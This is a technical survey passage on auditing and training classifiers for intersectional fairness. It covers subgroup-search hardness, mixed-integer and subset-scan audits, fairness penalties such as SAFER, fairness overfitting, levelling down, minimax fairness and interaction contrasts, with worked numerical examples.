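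The learning problem is called weak agnostic learning. The learner receives labelled examples and a family of rules, the best of which beats guessing by some margin. It must find a rule in the family that also beats guessing, possibly by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means no rule has to fit the examples perfectly, and "weak" means a slight advantage over guessing is enough.

A method that solves this problem can audit a classifier. The auditor gives it the protected attributes as inputs and the classifier's decisions as labels. If some subgroup has a weighted gap of $\gamma$, some rule predicts those labels with an accuracy of $\tfrac12+2\gamma$. Even if the method returns a rule with an accuracy of only $\tfrac12+\gamma$, the subgroup corresponding to that rule has a weighted gap of $\gamma/2$, which is evidence of a disparity.

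An auditing method can also solve learning problems. Suppose a researcher wants to use yes-or-no symptoms to predict which patients will respond to a drug, and half the patients respond. The researcher can treat the symptoms as protected attributes and the responses as a classifier's decisions, then run the audit. Membership in any subgroup it returns with a large weighted gap predicts the response better than guessing. A fast auditing method that always worked would therefore solve such learning problems quickly too.

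Kearns and colleagues assume an overall selection rate of 50% in their proof. At other rates, ranking subgroups by plain accuracy can put them in the wrong order. Under model A, predicting approval only for white men and predicting refusal only for Black women are both right 56% of the time, although the weighted gap is 0.032 for white men and 0.022 for Black women. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only subgroups of the same size. Giving the approved and refused groups equal total weight also solves it.

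### What the hardness results mean for real data

Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for conjunctions, rules such as "female and Black and over 40" that describe subgroups. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that even when some conjunction labels 99% of the examples correctly, finding one that labels just 51% correctly is NP-hard. The same holds however close the two percentages are to 100% and 50%, short of reaching them. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for a huge range of others, which most researchers think is impossible.

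This means a classifier could have a subgroup with a weighted gap of about 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25, and an auditor would have no fast method guaranteed to find even one subgroup with a gap above 0.01.

Looking for a more flexible rule does not help much, because the result of Feldman and colleagues also covers halfspaces, which are rules that add up points for each attribute and select everyone whose total passes a threshold. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (Ghoshal and Saket, 2019) extends the result to rules that combine any fixed number of halfspaces. A method that can return a rule of any form might still be fast. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2025) gives one that takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps for $n$ attributes, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $2^{n^{1/2}}$ for the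 previous best. This matters more for theory than for auditing, because a rule of arbitrary form may not correspond to any subgroup an auditor could name.

These results concern the hardest possible datasets, so they give little information about any particular one. Suppose 20 two-valued attributes are independent and evenly split, the selection rate is 50%, and the tolerance is 0.02. Only subgroups with at least 4% of the population can reach the tolerance, and a subgroup that fixes five attributes has about 3%. The auditor therefore has to check only the 87,440 subgroups that fix up to four attributes, out of 3.5 billion.

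The search is harder when most people share the same value of many attributes. Suppose the 20 attributes are medical conditions that each affect 5% of people independently. About 36% of people then have none of the 20. Each set of these conditions defines a subgroup, the people who have none of the conditions in the set. There are about a million such subgroups, and each contains at least 36% of the population, so the search can't skip any for being too small.

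The problem can be hard even when the data is well-behaved. Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow independent bell curves, with halfspaces as the subgroups. They showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast method can guarantee a useful audit, even if it only has to report whether an unfair subgroup exists. They give a fast method for halfspaces that contain exactly half the population, but leave conjunctions to future work.

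### Ordinary learning methods as auditors

Kearns and colleagues point out that standard learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. Their equivalence applies to each dataset separately, so a method that predicts the decisions well on one dataset can also audit the classifier on that dataset. In outline, they use linear regression on the protected attributes to predict how far each person's decision will differ from the average, and the people with a positive prediction form the suspected subgroup.

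This search is fast, but it can miss severe disparities. In the checkerboard example, neither sex nor race predicts the decision on its own, so the regression predicts no difference for anyone and finds no disparity. This is a failure of the search, since a halfspace can describe the subgroup of Black women. Adding a term for each combination of sex and race would fix this example, but with many attributes the auditor would again have too many combinations to list.

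Němeček and colleagues (2026) tested GerryFair, the software that implements this approach, on California census data. They treated the true labels as a classifier's decisions, drew samples of 50,000 people, and compared GerryFair with a more exhaustive search over the same kind of subgroup. Given up to 10,000 seconds, the more exhaustive search consistently found larger weighted gaps than GerryFair did, even though it had not finished. GerryFair can therefore pass a classifier that exceeds the tolerance.

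Subgroups defined by halfspaces can also be hard to interpret. In the commuting data, the worst conjunction was white women, but the worst halfspace that the exhaustive search found was defined by a weighted sum of 18 terms, and it is not obvious who belongs to it.

### Mixed-integer search

The exhaustive search uses mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Němeček and colleagues (2025) used it to compute Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD), the largest difference between any subgroup's share of one population and its share of another, such as people accepted and people rejected.

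The method treats the worst subgroup as a single-rule classifier that separates accepted people from rejected people. Its loss is the share of accepted people outside the subgroup plus the share of rejected people inside it, so the two populations have equal weight regardless of their sizes. White men make up 46.2% of the people model A accepts and 33.3% of those it rejects, so the loss is $0.538+0.333=0.872$, and $1-0.872$ is the MSD of 0.128. To find subgroups that are overrepresented among the rejected, the search also runs with the labels swapped.

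To turn this into an optimisation problem, let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ has attribute value $j$, let $u_j$ be 1 if the rule requires that value, and let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ belongs to the subgroup. Two sets of constraints connect them:

$$z_i \le 1-u_j(1-x_{ij}) \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad z_i \ge 1-\sum_j u_j(1-x_{ij}).$$

The first excludes anyone who lacks a required value, and the second includes everyone who has every required value. The solver finds the $u_j$ that maximize the difference in shares.

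A solver typically starts by allowing variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the largest disparity. It then divides the possible subgroup rules into branches, for example those that require "female" and those that do not, and calculates a limit for each. If a branch's limit is below the largest disparity found so far, the solver discards that branch. When no branches remain, the largest disparity found is proven to be the maximum.

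The 2025 experiments used ten datasets from a 2018 US census survey and no trained models. In five datasets, they compared Californians with different outcomes, such as incomes above and below $50,000. In the other five, they compared pairs of states.

| Data | People | Protected attributes | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 |
| Travel time | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 |
| Mobility | 80,329 | 11 | 11.6 million |
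| Employment | 378,817 | 11 | 18.4 million |
| Public health coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56.0 million |
| Five pairs of states | 13,837 to 192,278 | 14 | 5.77 billion each |

There were 250 runs, with five sample sizes per dataset and five repetitions of each, and each run was limited to ten minutes. The solver proved that it had found the maximum in all but 13 runs, which came from three datasets with many people and many attributes. Two general-purpose rule learners, Ripper and a version of BRCG, found smaller disparities than the solver, and their results could vary on the same data.

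Total variation distance is easier to compute than MSD, taking one pass over the occupied cells, but it needs far more data. In these experiments, its value often changed by about 0.3 between the smallest sample and the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wasserstein distances, which measure how much one population must change to match the other, were also slow to stabilise, and they can fail to reflect a severe disparity in one subgroup. They were between 0.15 and 0.2 for both Hawaii–Maine and Mississippi–New Hampshire, but the MSD was about 0.7 for one pair and 0.3 for the other. Maximum mean discrepancy was about as stable as MSD, but it can also fail to reflect such a disparity, and it does not identify a subgroup.

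These are good results for an audit that needs a proven maximum, but the baseline is the simplest way of listing every subgroup. With the shortcuts described earlier, a listing program could probably handle most of these datasets too. The solver's main advantage is that it can discard large parts of the search without the auditor having to work out which ones.

### Subset scanning

Subset scanning comes from research on detecting unusual patterns, such as disease outbreaks. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) uses it to find subgroups whose risk a model overestimates or underestimates. Its subgroups can also combine several values of the same attribute, as in "Black or Asian women under 40". Four attributes with five values each give 1,295 subgroups in the usual sense, but 923,521 if values can be combined.

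The scan scores each group by how much better the data fits if the odds of the outcome in that group are $q$ times what the auditor expected. If $e_i$ is the expected probability for person $i$ and $D_i$ is the actual result, the score of a group $S$ is

$$\max_q\left[\log q\sum_{i\in S} D_i-\sum_{i\in S}\log(1-e_i+q\,e_i)\right].$$

For small gaps, this score is roughly proportional to the number of people times the square of the gap, so subgroup size matters less than it does in the size-weighted gap. If the expected probability under model A is 52% for everyone, Black women score 9.9 and white men 5.2, whereas the size-weighted gap ranks white men higher.

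*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) explains why the scan is fast. The scan works on one attribute at a time, keeping the others fixed. For any $q$, each value of the attribute adds its own amount to the score, so the best combination includes exactly the values that add a positive amount. As $q$ increases, each value enters the combination at most once and leaves at most once. For an attribute with five values, the scan therefore has to score at most 9 of the 31 possible combinations. It then moves to another attribute, and stops when no change to a single attribute improves the score.

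Each step is exact, but the final group may not be the highest-scoring one. In the checkerboard example, a scan that starts with the whole population gains nothing by choosing a sex or a race, so it stops with a score of zero. If it starts with only Black people, it finds the difference between men and women. Boxer and colleagues therefore restart the scan from many random groups, 500 times in their study of the COMPAS reoffending scores, which makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

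To check that a high score is not due to chance, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes from a model with no bias and repeat the search on each simulated dataset. A real score counts as significant only if it is higher than nearly all of the simulated maximums. On COMPAS, after correcting the predictions for previous offences, they found that 60% of men under 25 reoffended, compared with a predicted 50%. Among women charged with misdemeanours who had risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, 21% reoffended, compared with a predicted 38%. This irregular list of scores suggests the scan may be partly fitting noise, even though the result passed the test ($p=0.035$) and the search included a penalty for complicated groups.

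Boxer and colleagues' scan compares subgroups of a protected class with similar people outside it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 42% of Black people and 20% of everyone else as high risk. The gap was wider among men, at 44% and 19%, so the scan singled out Black men. In tests on 100 partly artificial datasets with a planted bias, the scan identified the affected group more accurately than GerryFair did. However, it had an advantage because the planted groups had exactly the form it searches for.

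### A proven maximum or just a bad subgroup

When any of these methods returns a conjunction, the auditor can confirm that subgroup's gap by counting. The methods differ in what the auditor can conclude about the subgroups a method does not return.

| Method | What it establishes about all other subgroups in the data |
|---|---|
| Full listing | None is worse |
| Mixed-integer search, finished | None is worse, if the solver is correct |
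| Mixed-integer search, stopped early | None is worse than the solver's current upper limit |
| Regression auditor | Nothing |
| Subset scan | Nothing certain, though many restarts make a miss less likely |

A regression or a scan is therefore enough to show that a model is unfair, but certifying that no subgroup exceeds a tolerance requires listing every subgroup or running a mixed-integer search. The search does not always have to finish. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the solver stops after finding a largest disparity of 0.03 and proving that no subgroup's disparity exceeds 0.045, the classifier passes.

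Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers are fast partly because they use shortcuts and rounding, which can produce wrong answers. If a solver wrongly reports that no worse subgroup exists, the error is hard to detect because checking the result means repeating the search. For a certificate with legal consequences, it would be sensible to compare the solver's results on a smaller set of attributes with a full listing of the subgroups.

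Even when a search provably finds the largest gap, the proof covers only the data searched. Zhang and Neill searched half of a dataset and checked the result on the other half, where the significant biases were in the same direction but smaller. To report the size of a gap, and not just its existence, an auditor should measure it on people whose data was not used in the search.

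## Training models to reduce the largest gap

Once an audit has found the worst-treated subgroup, a developer can correct the model for that subgroup, search for the new worst one, and repeat. Most methods for training fairer models do some version of this. They shrink gaps in the training data fairly reliably, but it is less clear whether they shrink gaps for new people or make the worst-treated people better off.

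### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest error whose size-weighted gap in false positive rates is at most $\gamma$ for every subgroup. A solution always exists, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no gaps. But there are too many subgroups to handle every constraint directly, so they turn the problem into a game between two algorithms, an auditor and a learner. The auditor finds the subgroup that exceeds the limit by the most and adds a penalty of $C$ times the excess. The learner then chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of error and penalties.

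The fine simply changes the cost of individual mistakes, so the learner can use ordinary learning methods. Suppose the false positive rate is too high in a subgroup that contains a share $q$ of the people who would default. In units of one ordinary error, approving a person who would default now costs

$$1 + C\,(x_i - q),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. With $C = 10$ and $q = 0.2$, a mistaken approval inside the subgroup counts as nine errors. Outside the subgroup it counts as minus one, so the learner earns credit for the mistake. This is because the mistake raises the average with which the auditor compares the subgroup.

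A learner that responded only to the latest fine could swing endlessly from one subgroup to another. Kearns and colleagues tested a version called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. The final model is a random draw from all the classifiers the learner has chosen, so its rates are fair only on average over the draws, and two identical applicants can get different answers. For example, a draw between a classifier that favours men and one that favours women could pass the fairness test, although neither would pass alone.

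Fictitious play eventually converges if both players solve their own problems perfectly, but nobody has proved that it converges quickly. Kearns and colleagues prove a faster rate for a version in which the learner adds random noise to its costs. Their formula still gives about 66 billion rounds for a dataset of 1,994 records, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95% confidence.

Their 2018 experiment used a dataset of that size, Communities and Crime. The classifier used 122 features to predict whether an American community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The auditor could select any subgroup defined by a weighted sum of 18 race-related attributes. Most runs settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. At one end of the resulting range of models, the error was about 21% and the auditor found no unfairness. At the other end, the error was about 12% and the largest weighted gap was 0.025, which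 could mean a 10-point gap for low-crime communities that make up a quarter of the data. Always predicting low crime has an error of 30%, so removing all the unfairness the auditor could find halved the model's advantage over that rule.

This showed that the game could work on real data, but Kearns and colleagues measured everything on their training data. Their auditor was also a regression, which can miss subgroups with large gaps. The theorem doesn't guarantee the small gaps they found, because with the fine they used, $C = 10$, it allows the gap to exceed the limit by 0.1, four times the largest gap in the range of models.

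### Penalties on differential fairness

A penalty is simpler than a game. The developer trains the model to minimise

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \max(0,\ \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{target}}),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the differential fairness of the current model and $\lambda$ sets how much fairness counts. Foulds and colleagues use a penalty of this kind. Training works by small adjustments, and a yes-or-no decision changes in jumps, so the developer usually calculates $\epsilon$ from the model's predicted probabilities.

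When approvals determine $\epsilon$, it depends only on the highest and lowest rates, so each training step acts on two cells. Model A, the imaginary lender, approves 60% of 400 white men and 30% of 100 Black women. Approving one more Black woman lowers $\epsilon$ by about 0.033, while refusing one more white man lowers it by about 0.004. The penalty therefore favours approving more people in the worse-treated cell, at least when that cell is small.

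The same arithmetic is a problem in very small cells. If a lender approves 3 of the 10 people in the lowest cell, approving one more lowers $\epsilon$ by 0.29, whether or not the low rate was due to chance. Němeček and colleagues also point out that with many protected attributes, the constant used to smooth the counts determines the value of $\epsilon$, which makes the measure uninformative.

### One discriminator for many groups

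The method that Kim and colleagues published in October 2025 leaves the smallest cells out of training. The developer lists every group defined by one or two attributes, plus every cell above a minimum size, and trains the model to produce scores with the same distribution inside and outside each listed group. This is stricter than requiring equal approval rates.

A common way to do this is to train a second model, a discriminator, to predict from people's scores whether they belong to a group. If it can't do better than chance, the distributions match. Training a separate discriminator for each group would be slow, so Kim and colleagues use one for the whole list. They record each person's memberships as a row of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the discriminator predicts a weighted sum of that row. Training adjusts both the discriminator's predictions and the weights to make the fit as close as possible,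 while adjusting the classifier's scores to make it worse. The name "doubly regressing" refers to fitting both sides of the regression, the predictions and the weighted sum.

Putting all the weight on one group gives the ordinary test for that group. The best fit over all possible weights is therefore at least as good as the fit for the worst group, so reducing the best fit lowers an upper limit on the worst disparity. Training took only 27% longer when the number of possible cells rose from 16 to 16,384.

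Kim and colleagues used four main datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Cells with any records | Cells with at most 1% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 16 | 2 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 60,420 | 4 | 0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 3,365 | 24 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 1,180 | 1,175 |

They compared their method with a penalty on single-attribute gaps, their own version of the learner-auditor approach, and a method that adjusts scores after training. On Adult and the Dutch data, their method did about as well as the other two methods that work during training. On Communities and Crime, it achieved a better trade-off with accuracy than the single-attribute penalty for both cells and single attributes, but it beat the learner-auditor approach only on single attributes.

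Kim and colleagues measured disparity between cells as the largest size-weighted gap, so the result on Communities and Crime mainly concerns the five larger cells and the single-attribute groups.

On Adult, a version that targets equalized odds cut the largest size-weighted gap in true positive rates from 0.0565 to 0.0056, and the largest in false positive rates from 0.0284 to 0.0004. FairICP, a rival method, reached 0.0154 and 0.0043. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.4% under both methods. Always predicting a low income would be right about 75% of the time, so the fairer models lost about half of their advantage over that rule.

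### Exact constraints, added as needed

Němeček and colleagues took a stricter approach in January 2026. They use mixed-integer optimisation, which they also use for auditing, to find the most accurate simple classifier that keeps every subgroup's weighted gap in false positive rates within a limit. The solver starts with no fairness constraints. Whenever it finds a candidate classifier, a second search looks for a subgroup that exceeds the limit. If there is one, the solver rejects the candidate, adds a constraint for that subgroup and continues.

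Training a model this way takes surprisingly few constraints. On the five Californian datasets from the audit experiments, which had up to 56 million possible subgroups, no model needed constraints for more than 47. When subgroups were combinations of attribute values, the average number of constraints ranged from 0.8 on the mobility data to 22.5 on the employment data. Correcting a few of the worst subgroups was usually enough to bring the rest within the limit.

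The researchers trained linear classifiers on 10,000 people and tested them on another 10,000. They limited the gap to 0.01 on four datasets and to 0.005 on the mobility data, where an unconstrained model already met the 0.01 limit. The constrained models kept almost exactly to the limit on the training data. On the test data, their gaps were mostly below 1.5 times the limit and notably smaller than those of the unconstrained models. The loss of accuracy was modest, and negligible on some datasets.

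The other baseline was GerryFair, the software for the learner-auditor game. On the public health coverage data, it was less accurate than the new method and exceeded the limit even in training. Both methods had four hours to run, but GerryFair often took almost eight.

The guarantee applies to size-weighted gaps, so a limit of 0.01 does not protect a subgroup with fewer than 100 negative labels among the 10,000 people. The approach also suits only fairly simple models. In preliminary tests with sets of three rules, the solver sometimes had difficulty finding an accurate model within the time limit.

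### SAFER

SAFER, the November 2026 method from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, mainly penalises gaps that are too large to be explained by chance. Its main term is the average over subgroups of a smoothed version of

$$\max\left(0,\ |\text{gap}| - 1.96\,s\right), \qquad s = \frac{|\text{gap}|}{\sqrt{\Lambda}}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ measures how much better the data fit if the subgroup has its own rate than if it shares one rate with everyone else, and $s$ acts as a standard error. Suppose a model approves 30% of a subgroup and 50% of a much larger population. If the subgroup has 10 people, the threshold $1.96s$ is about 31 points, so the 20-point gap receives almost no penalty. If it has 100 people, the threshold is about 10 points, and the penalty applies to the remaining 10 points of the gap.

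Training holds the threshold fixed during each step, so the model can't lower its penalty just by making a rate look more uncertain. An alternative version used the ordinary standard error, which can fall close to zero in very small groups. On Adult, groups affected by this made up 2.7% of cases but accounted for 99% of that version's penalty.

SAFER also includes a small term that applies to every gap. Without it, the pressure to reduce gaps weakens as they approach the threshold. On a small training sample from the COMPAS reoffending data, the average significant excess stopped falling at about 6 points without the term, compared with 1.8 points for the full method.

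The experiments covered equal opportunity on five datasets. The next table compares SAFER with a similar method that penalizes the square of every gap, however weak the evidence for that gap. For each method, the table uses the setting with the lowest log-loss among those reported to halve the average significant excess. Log-loss measures prediction error and gives the most weight to confident mistakes.

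| Dataset | Training records | Subgroups | Excess without a fairness term (points) | Excess with SAFER (points) | SAFER log-loss | Log-loss with every gap penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,522 | 228 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 500 | 32 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit | 15,000 | 285 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
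| US health coverage | 25,000 | 71 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did best on all five, but the difference is large only on Adult. On COMPAS, the other penalty cut the excess by 49%, just short of the target. Two versions of another penalty method, FAIRRET, met the target but had higher log-loss. Three older methods mostly failed to meet it.

A smaller set of runs compares SAFER with training without a fairness term. On Adult, cutting the average excess from 4.1 to 2.8 points raised the log-loss only slightly, from 0.334 to 0.337. Cutting it further, to 0.5 points, raised the log-loss to 0.387, which removed nearly a quarter of the model's advantage over giving everyone the same 25% chance of a high income.

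SAFER's gate, which ignores weakly supported gaps, doesn't explain most of the method's success. Removing the gate made no difference on COMPAS, where most gaps were significant, and did harm on Adult only at high penalty weights. A bigger factor on Adult was that SAFER targets yes-or-no decisions more closely than the other penalties, which use raw probabilities. The gate mattered most on German credit, where there was almost no significant disparity to correct. A strong penalty left the log-loss there at about 0.53 with the gate but raised it to 0.69 without the gate, about the same as predicting 50% for everyone.

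These results also use the measure that SAFER was designed to reduce, averaged over subgroups. They don't show that the largest gap fell.

### Fairness overfitting

The damage on German credit is an example of fairness overfitting, in which a model corrects chance differences in its training data. Suppose a model approves 85% of qualified people in every cell. Among 100 cells with five qualified people each, about 16 will by chance have three or fewer approved, which looks like a gap of at least 25 points. A penalty on every gap pushes the model to approve the refused people in those cells, perhaps by loosening whichever criteria they failed. This makes its predictions worse and doesn't benefit new applicants, because there was never a real gap.

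Overfitting can also waste effort when a gap is real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tests this on artificial data with one large group and 34 small ones, 24 of which had a true positive rate 15 points below the large group's. Twelve of these had only about six people with positive labels in the training data. Their average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| | Training data | New data | Log-loss |
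|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 18.5 | 20.0 | 0.356 |
| Penalty on every gap | 9.5 | 16.3 | 0.466 |
| SAFER | 8.7 | 12.9 | 0.457 |

The ordinary penalty cut the gap by 9 points in training but by less than 4 on new data. SAFER cut it by about 10 points in training and 7 on new data, even though its gate ignores most gaps in groups this small. This is probably because larger groups in the simulation had the same shortfall, so correcting the model for them also helped the small groups. A small group with a shortfall that larger groups don't share would not benefit this way. Both methods also made predictions much worse overall.

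The pattern is similar on real data. Kim and colleagues sorted subgroups by size and compared each one's gap on test data with and without their method. Large subgroups improved consistently. Medium-sized ones improved if the minimum size for inclusion in training was not too high. For small subgroups, the improvement was around zero or negative and varied widely, even when the minimum was low enough to include them. They conclude that it is better to concentrate on subgroups where fairness in training carries over to new data.

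Simpler models may overfit less. When Němeček and colleagues penalized their linear models for using many features, more than half of the coefficients fell to zero, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. Unfairness on the test data often fell notably in models constrained on the broader, weighted-sum type of subgroup.

### Levelling down

Training can shrink the gap on new data by treating the better-off group worse, without helping the worse-off group, which is called levelling down. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women. After fairness training, it wrongly refuses 28% of the men and 30% of the women. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 2, and the ratio of true positive rates has risen from 0.78 to 0.97, enough to pass a four-fifths test. But no more qualified women get loans, and the model wrongly refuses 18 more of every hundred qualified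 men.

The men's loss in the example helps nobody, which makes it different from redistribution. A lender with a fixed number of loans, for instance, may have to refuse some men to approve more women.

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fair Without Leveling Down* that levelling down is especially easy to miss in intersectional work. When there are many cells, most people belong to neither the best-treated nor the worst-treated one. If the best-treated cell holds 2% of qualified applicants, raising its error rate by 18 points raises the overall rate by only 0.36 points. A developer who looks at the largest gap and the overall accuracy would see the gap shrink substantially while accuracy hardly changed.

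Training to reduce the largest gap can reward a model for doing worse on some groups. In the game that Kearns and colleagues designed, a large enough penalty rewards the learner for mistakes outside the named subgroup. A penalty on differential fairness also falls when the highest rate drops. Maheshwari and colleagues compare two models, one with true positive rates of 50% in its worst group and 60% in its best, and the other with 65% and 95%. The second is better for both groups, but its $\epsilon$ is 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the first, so it counts as less fair under differential fairness.

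### Alpha-intersectional fairness

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a measure that also takes into account how well the worst group does. If $e_w$ is the error rate of the worst-treated group and $e_b$ that of the best-treated group, the score is

$$\alpha\, e_w + (1-\alpha)\, R,$$

where lower is better, $R$ compares the two groups, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula they print for $R$ is $e_b/e_w$. This equals 1 when the groups are equal and falls as the best group pulls ahead, so it rewards inequality. Using $R = 1 - e_b/e_w$ instead corrects the direction, and the scores below do so. They compare the lender's original and levelled-down models with a third that helps women at some cost to men.

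| | Men wrongly refused | Women wrongly refused | Gap (points) | Score, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Score, $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 30% | 20 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Levelled down | 28% | 30% | 2 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Third model | 15% | 24% | 9 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, the levelled-down model still scores best. The third model overtakes it only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.84. Levelling down also improves on the original model's score at every $\alpha$ below 1, because the worst group's error stays the same while the groups become more equal. People using a single score to detect levelling down can therefore miss it. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend varying $\alpha$ to explore the whole trade-off, which is more informative, but reporting the two error rates would serve much the same purpose.

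They benchmarked several popular methods for promoting fairness during training on a range of datasets, and found no consistent improvement over a simple model trained without fairness constraints. Many of the methods improved their scores on older measures by harming the best-treated group alone, or by harming both the best-treated and worst-treated groups.

It is unclear whether the newer methods do better. The main comparisons for all three report gaps alongside overall accuracy or log-loss, which isn't enough to tell whether the worst-treated group was helped or the gaps shrank through levelling down. Some results are concerning. When Kim and colleagues nearly eliminated the weighted gaps on Adult, accuracy fell by 5 points, so some people must have received worse predictions. On the artificial data used to test SAFER, the strongest penalties brought the gaps close to zero by making the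 model treat almost everyone the same. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* rightly calls those models degenerate and leaves them out of its comparison. Reporting the worst-treated group's error rate before and after training would show much more directly whether that group was helped.

### Lowering the worst group's error

Minimax group fairness drops the gap altogether and minimises the highest error rate of any group:

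$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \max_g\ e_g.$$

This is the score from Maheshwari and colleagues with $\alpha = 1$. It favours the third model in the table, whose worst error rate is 24%, and does not reward the levelled-down model. It is also close to the Rawlsian idea of judging a system by how the worst-off fare.

Diana, Gill and colleagues developed methods for minimizing the highest group error rate in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021). Training can be set up as a game between a learner and an auditor, in which the auditor gives more weight to whichever group has the highest error rate. These weights are never negative, so a mistake never lowers the learner's loss, whereas it can when the auditor penalizes the gap between groups.

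On its own, the minimax rule can allow needless harm. The original and levelled-down models both have a worst error rate of 30%, so the rule ranks them equally. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) also requires that no other available model lowers one group's error without raising another's. This excludes the levelled-down model whenever the original is available.

Minimax fairness does not guarantee equal error rates. Under this criterion, error rates of 2% and 24% count as better than rates of 24.5% and 25%, though the first pair may look much worse to a court or regulator. Minimax fairness can also raise the overall error rate considerably when the worst-treated group is small. If women make up 5% of qualified applicants, moving from the original model to the third lowers their error rate by 6 points but raises the overall rate from 11% to about 15.5%. Diana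 and colleagues offer a relaxed version that lets the developer accept a somewhat higher worst-group error in return for better overall accuracy.

The approach also needs an outcome that is clearly bad for the person, such as a wrongful refusal. It makes little sense for selection rates, because a lender could maximise the lowest rate by approving everyone.

Minimax training also does not solve the problem of small cells. If a tiny group has the highest observed error rate by chance, the learner will mostly fit noise. A group whose outcomes are very hard to predict may keep the highest error rate however the model is trained, and lowering the second-highest rate then does not improve the minimax objective.

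## What the largest gap leaves out: interaction effects and the choice of attributes

Model A, the imaginary lender, approves 60% of white men and 30% of Black women. Part of that 30-point gap may come from a disadvantage that all women share, and part from one that all Black applicants share. The rest may affect Black women alone. The largest gap is 30 points whatever the size of each part, so some critics argue that it doesn't measure what makes discrimination intersectional. Others object that the definition doesn't specify which attributes an audit should include.

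### The interaction contrast

White women's approval rate is 10 points below white men's, and so is Black men's. If these two shortfalls simply added up, Black women would be 20 points below white men, at 40%. Their actual rate is 30%, which leaves 10 points unexplained. In general, with $r$ for each cell's approval rate,

$$\text{interaction contrast} = r_{BW} - r_{WW} - r_{BM} + r_{WM}.$$

For model A this is $0.30 - 0.50 - 0.50 + 0.60 = -0.10$. Research on health inequality uses the same arithmetic. *Intersectional equity in health care*, a study of northern Sweden, would call the 30-point gap the joint disparity, the two 10-point shortfalls the referent disparities, and the remaining 10 points the excess intersectional disparity.

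The next table compares model A with three other lenders. All four have a largest pairwise difference of 30 points and a min-max ratio of 0.50.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 30% | −10 |
| Shortfalls add up exactly | 60% | 45% | 45% | 30% | 0 |
| Only Black women fare worse | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% | −30 |
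| Everyone but white men fares equally badly | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% | +30 |

Real data can come close to the bottom row. *When social identities intersect* examined stunted growth among children in India. Compared with Hindu children from forward castes, Muslim children from the Scheduled Castes, at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, had a joint disparity of 0.17 on a risk-ratio scale. The disparity was 0.16 for religion alone and 0.17 for caste alone, so the joint disparity was about half their sum.

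Ranking groups by interaction can also give a different order from ranking them by gap. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* used the 2020 census to study who lacked social security coverage. It found that 19.8% of indigenous women with disabilities had no coverage, 1.6 points more than the separate penalties for disability, indigenous identity and sex would predict. Indigenous men with disabilities were more likely to lack coverage, at 22.1%, but their excess over the prediction was only 0.6 points.

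The contrast is harder to estimate than the gap because it combines the sampling errors of four rates instead of two. If model A's 1,000 applicants are a sample, the 30-point gap between Black women and white men has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the interaction contrast of −10 points has a margin of about 14. The audit therefore establishes a large gap but doesn't rule out that the two shortfalls are additive.

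### Differences, ratios and the sign of an interaction

The size of an interaction depends on whether the auditor uses differences or ratios. On a ratio scale, the auditor asks whether the disadvantages multiply:

$$\frac{r_{BW}\, r_{WM}}{r_{WW}\, r_{BM}} = \frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.50 \times 0.50} = 0.72.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no interaction. White women and Black men each have five-sixths of white men's rate, so multiplying gives a predicted rate of 41.7% for Black women, slightly more than the 40% from adding. For model B, which approves far fewer people, the contrast is −2 points and the ratio is 0.71. Model B's interaction is a fifth the size of model A's when measured as a difference, but slightly stronger when measured as a ratio.

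The direction of an interaction effect can even depend on whether the separate effects of race and gender are added or multiplied. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 25% of Black women. The rate for Black women is higher than the 20% expected from adding the two 20-point shortfalls, but lower than the 26.7% expected from multiplying the two approval ratios.

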